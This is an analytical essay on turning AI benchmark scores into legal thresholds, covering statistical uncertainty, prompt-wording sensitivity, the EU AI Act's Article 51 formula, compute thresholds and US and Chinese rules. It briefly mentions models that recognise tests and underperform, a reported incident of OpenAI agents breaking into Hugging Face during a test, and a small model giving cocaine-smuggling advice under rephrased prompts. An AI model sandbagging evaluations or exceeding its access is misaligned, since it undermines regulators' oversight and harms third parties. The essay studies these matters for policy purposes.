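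The law has to settle who bears this uncertainty. If 65 percent is a minimum for reliability, the regulator could require the whole interval to lie above it, which would take a score of about 69 percent. If 65 percent marks a dangerous capability, the regulator might prefer to start the duties at about 61 percent, because the true rate could already be 65 percent.

Differences between models are uncertain too. In Pigott's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent, but the gap was not statistically significant, even with five runs on each of the 100 tasks. A leaderboard would still rank Claude above GPT. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

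In its January draft, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. A companion document, described in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes two things a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

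For example, a model that always gets the same 325 of 500 questions right and the same 175 wrong has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 65 percent. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about four points either way, because it might have done better or worse on another 500 questions. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Lawmakers will usually need generalized accuracy, because laws are concerned with how a model performs beyond the particular questions in a benchmark.

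The four-point figure also assumes that the 500 questions are roughly a random sample of that wider population. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and a model that can solve one problem from a project may be able to solve many of the others. The true uncertainty about coding in general is therefore probably larger. The interval doesn't account for contamination either, so a benchmark with 5,000 leaked questions would have a narrow interval around an inflated score.

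### Sensitivity to wording

A score can also depend on how the tester phrases the instructions. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Benchmarks* using AIRBench, a set of dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. A model does well if it refuses them. The researchers paired each of 160 requests with 20 versions of the surrounding instructions, which differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation. Eleven models produced 35,200 responses, which another language model graded.

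For most of the models, the gap between the best and worst wording was at least 5 percent, and for Mixtral 8x7B it reached 20 percent. Qwen2-7B refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine when the instructions took one form and gave advice when they took another. If a law required models to refuse 90 percent of such requests, some could pass or fail depending on which wording the tester chose.

The smaller gaps are weaker evidence. The paper doesn't report how much scores changed when a model received the same prompt twice, so part of a 5 percent gap could be chance. It also reports no check of the grading model against human graders. All 11 models were fairly small, at 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, so leading models may be less sensitive to wording.

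However, leading models' scores can depend heavily on other parts of the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, with the standard software that connects models to the test. It scored 99.9 percent with a different connection, called a provider adapter, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure.

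The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to grade every model's output in the same way, but to adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. Adapting the prompts suits a law about dangerous capabilities. For a law about reliability, the tester should use the set-up of the actual product. A regulator concerned with refusals should try many wordings and look at the worst result, because people who want dangerous advice can keep rephrasing their request.

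Stanovsky and colleagues go further and conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks to certify safety. They compare benchmarks with car crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they understand how speed and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a language model refuse a request. A model that refuses one wording may therefore comply with another that looks less likely to succeed, and testers cannot reliably set an upper bound on the risk.

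They would instead sort uses of AI into two tiers. For high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or legal decisions, a human would have to take part, and auditors would examine what the system did in practice. Lower-risk uses, such as summarizing documents, would need only warnings or disclaimers, like the labels on hazardous household products.

Regulators often accept empirical evidence without a full account of the mechanism. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it works, although scientists still disagree about how. The International Network's guidance likewise allows evaluators to choose a benchmark because it predicts outcomes of interest. A drug trial is informative because its participants resemble future patients and the researchers measure the outcome that matters. A benchmark could meet the same standard if its questions resembled real use and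 its scores had already predicted real failures.

This reply works better for some laws than for others. Evidence of that kind could support a claim that a customer-service system gives wrong answers less than 2 percent of the time, but it could not guarantee that a model will never help someone build a weapon, where a single failure may be too many. The two-tier proposal has its own problems. Audits of real use happen after some of the harm is done, and like benchmarks, they need a clear definition of failure and enough cases. Human oversight also needs testing because people may approve whatever the system suggests, a risk that Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge.

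When a high score brings legal duties, developers have a reason to aim for a low one. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also have a reason to score low.

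## Turning a score into a legal threshold

The EU AI Act creates this incentive. If a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer has extra duties to test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A high benchmark score can put a model in that category. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

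### Article 51

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators must judge using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also add a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact. The article does not specify which benchmarks to use or what score a model must reach.

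The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, or ten trillion trillion. A developer above this threshold can still argue that its model is an exception, and benchmark scores would be natural evidence for that argument. The Commission could also use benchmarks to put a strong model in this category even if it took less computation to train.

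When technical progress makes it necessary, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under powers granted in the original law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10^25 in September, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

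### From four scores to one number

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), by outside experts working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most detailed plan for using benchmarks under Article 51. The plan is to combine several benchmark scores into one number and compare it with a reference model's. The worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks.

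The researchers combine the four benchmark scores with principal component analysis. They first subtract each benchmark's average and divide by the spread of its scores, so that all four are on the same scale. With only two benchmarks, one could plot each model as a dot on a graph. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, the dots form a diagonal band, and a line along the band runs from weak models to strong ones. Principal component analysis finds the line along which the dots are most spread out, and it works equally well with four benchmarks. A model's position along this line is its overall score, which the researchers interpret as general capability.

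In their data, this line captures 69 percent of the variation among the models. The overall score ignores the rest, such as a model being much better at programming than at science. If P, G, M and H are a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written from 0 to 1, the formula is:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

The final subtraction sets the average of the 33 models at zero. A model has high-impact capabilities if it reaches 0.99, which was the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Here is the calculation for an invented model:

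| Benchmark | What it tests | Model's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, with ten answer options | 0.75 | 2.60 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that are hard for experts | 0.55 | 3.27 | 1.80 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics collection | 0.60 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.90 | 1.98 | 1.78 |

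The contributions add up to 6.91. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 1.66, so the model is inside the category.

Nine of the 33 real models reached the threshold. Mistral Large just missed it, with 0.94. Three more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, would have been enough, and the standard error of its score on that benchmark is about seven questions. Even rounding can change the result this close to the threshold. GPT-4o scores 0.98 when its own results are put into the published formula, so it fails the threshold it was used to set.

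The choice of reference model matters much more than the statistics. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o only as an illustration and leave the real choice to the regulator. If the regulator chose o1-preview, a stronger model in the same table, only two of the 33 models would qualify, and the invented model would not. By contrast, replacing the formula with a plain average of the four scores would select the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a version of this simpler method, which a regulator would find easier to explain in court.

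The researchers call the example a proof of concept, and some of its data are clearly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 percent on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o's 48 percent. The researchers estimated a few missing results statistically, which may explain that figure. Such errors affect the weights and the average for every other model.

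### Keeping the formula hard to game

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the results were by adding random errors to the scores and removing benchmarks one at a time. The order of the models changed little. When the errors had a standard deviation of five points, about 4 percent of the pairs of models swapped places. But random errors partly cancel out, whereas contamination raises all of a model's scores and deliberate underperformance lowers them all.

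Raising all four scores by 10 points adds 1.015 to the total. That is more than the gap between the average model and the threshold, so contamination of this size could move an average model into the most advanced group. A developer who wanted to avoid the duties would aim for lower scores. If the invented model lost seven points on each benchmark, its total would fall to 0.95 and it would no longer be in the category.

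An exemption in the proposal makes avoidance even easier. To save the cost of running the full set of tests on weak models, the researchers suggest exempting any model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, though they describe the percentage as illustrative. If the invented model scored 64 percent on that test and kept its other results, the formula would still give it 1.37, well inside the category, but nobody would calculate the formula because the model would be exempt.

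Under the proposal's safeguards, the regulator would prescribe how to run each test, and developers could not train on the questions, whether to raise or lower a score. The regulator could also keep hidden test sets to look for overfitting or deliberate underperformance. If its staff got much better results than the developer with the same method, the staff's results would count.

The researchers also expect reputation to discourage underperformance, since customers may take a low score to mean a poor product. This is a weak safeguard if a developer can advertise one score and submit another. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points, which shows how much the set-up can affect a score. A prescribed procedure would limit this for question-and-answer tests, but the researchers concede that underperformance is easier on tests where a model uses tools. Reputation also doesn't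 prevent underperformance when a model recognizes a test and does worse without its developer's knowledge.

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, so Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to review the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions every six months. They would replace a benchmark once the three best models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. They say HumanEval may already have been saturated in May 2025, five months before they published the proposal.

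The proposal's wider set of benchmarks shows why reviews have to cover more than saturation. It adds part of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which OpenAI later found many faulty problems. The saturation rule alone would not have removed SWE-bench Verified, because faulty tests kept legitimate scores well below 100 percent. The regulator would have had to use its separate power under the proposal to lower the assumed maximum score when some questions are unanswerable.

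Six-monthly reviews would be hard to fit into EU procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. A developer could also start training a model under one threshold and release it under another. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Leaving the benchmarks to technical standards would also take time. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

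### The legal question determines what the score has to prove

The definition of high-impact capabilities is comparative, so a regulator has to know which models are the most advanced to apply it. A ranking can largely answer that question. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite the ImageNot experiment as evidence that rankings carry over between benchmarks, but that experiment used image classifiers, and rankings of language models are less stable. A ranking also doesn't show where the "most advanced" group ends, so someone has to decide that on policy grounds.

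The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and society. None of the four benchmarks measures these. The researchers say their report does not cover whether their method is suitable for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities automatically counts as one with systemic risk. Legislators may attach duties to something easy to observe, and often do, as when they require a license for every vehicle above a certain weight. In a dispute over whether a model belongs in the category, the Commission would therefore need to show only that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But it could not cite a benchmark score as proof that the model is dangerous, or that a model below the threshold is safe.

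When a threshold depends on how models compare with the leaders, a model can also drop out of the regulated category while remaining as dangerous as before. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two years later, many models are better, so the regulator raises the threshold and the older model falls below it. The Commission could keep it in the category by a separate decision, but would need evidence about the model's effects. An absolute threshold for the dangerous ability would avoid this problem, provided someone could measure the ability well.

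### Training compute

A compute threshold avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, so it knows early which duties to expect. Because the figure doesn't depend on test answers, leaked questions can't inflate it, and neither the developer nor the model can lower it through poor test performance.

Developers, however, keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). He said that a large part of the recent gains in capability came from better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says this total includes the later stages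 of training. It adds that if proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, dangerous models may soon come from clusters too small to monitor.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Anthropic supported that figure as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the higher threshold had left a serious incident outside regulation, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

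David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and so favor rich laboratories. He also said the threshold is about a hundredth of the computation associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure a few days later weakens that comparison, but it is qualified by the word "most", so the company's largest models may have used far more. The objection about cost still stands. In Europe, the same threshold will soon cover tens of models, which seems too many for a category meant for the most advanced. Raising it would exclude some strong, efficient models, so compute works better as an inexpensive first screen than as the final test.

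OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers use reinforcement learning to improve its behavior and problem-solving. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example directly relevant to Article 51. GPT-4o, the reference model in the Joint Research Centre proposal, had roughly the same loss as OpenAI's later o3, but its capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. A limit on loss would have treated the two alike and encouraged developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

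### Capability and safety tests together

Vanschoren, one of the three researchers behind the formula, also wrote a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). It proposes classifying models by both their general capabilities and their harmful tendencies, because a model can be less capable overall than the leading models and still be willing and able to help with a cyberattack.

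All models would first undergo inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those that scored high enough, or that developers intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests of specific dangers. Experts would also probe them for weaknesses that a fixed set of questions misses. This process comes closer to the legal meaning of systemic risk than the formula does, and it reserves the expensive tests for the models most likely to need them.

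Its weakness is the quality of the safety benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature but says the evaluation of manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage. Yet the first, inexpensive round is supposed to detect these two dangers in every model.

Some of the suggested tests also have doubtful construct validity. For manipulation, the study lists TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A skilled manipulator could still get full marks. For loss of control, it cites the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50 percent reliability. This mainly measures ability. It indicates how much a model could do without supervision, but is weak evidence of whether it would resist being stopped. Counting such a measure as a safety test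 would largely repeat the capability test.

### Transparency, incident reports and audits

US states have mostly avoided setting a benchmark score. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

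This approach suits a field whose measurements are still poor. Developers can change their tests as models improve, without waiting for legislators. Incident reports could also provide a record of real failures, which benchmarks lack, and regulators could compare that record with earlier scores. After a few years, they might be able to say whether models that scored well on a certain safety test caused fewer incidents.

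But requiring developers to publish a framework does not make the framework strict. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its models do well, set a generous threshold and still comply fully with the law. An auditor can check that the company ran the tests it promised, but needs an outside standard to judge whether they were the right ones. These laws also still need revenue or compute thresholds to determine which developers they cover. California may be moving toward more direct control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state announced proposals in November 2026 that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

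### Fixed pass rates

China has gone furthest in turning test results into requirements. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document, covers chatbots and similar services for the public. It reportedly calls for acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample of test questions. A service must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

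With fixed rates, a company knows exactly what it has to achieve. The pair of refusal tests is well designed because a model can't pass by refusing everything, as it could if the benchmark only checked that it refuses unsafe requests. The requirements also define the property being tested by listing the kinds of content that count as unacceptable, including political content that the Chinese government prohibits. The scores can therefore support a claim that a service follows Chinese content rules, but a regulator elsewhere could not use them as evidence that the model is safe more broadly.

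A pass rate also weights all failures equally. A model that gave mild insults in a tenth of its answers would score 90 percent, and so would one that explained how to make explosives in a tenth of its answers. A service could fail every question on one dangerous subject and still pass, as long as that subject made up less than a tenth of the sample.
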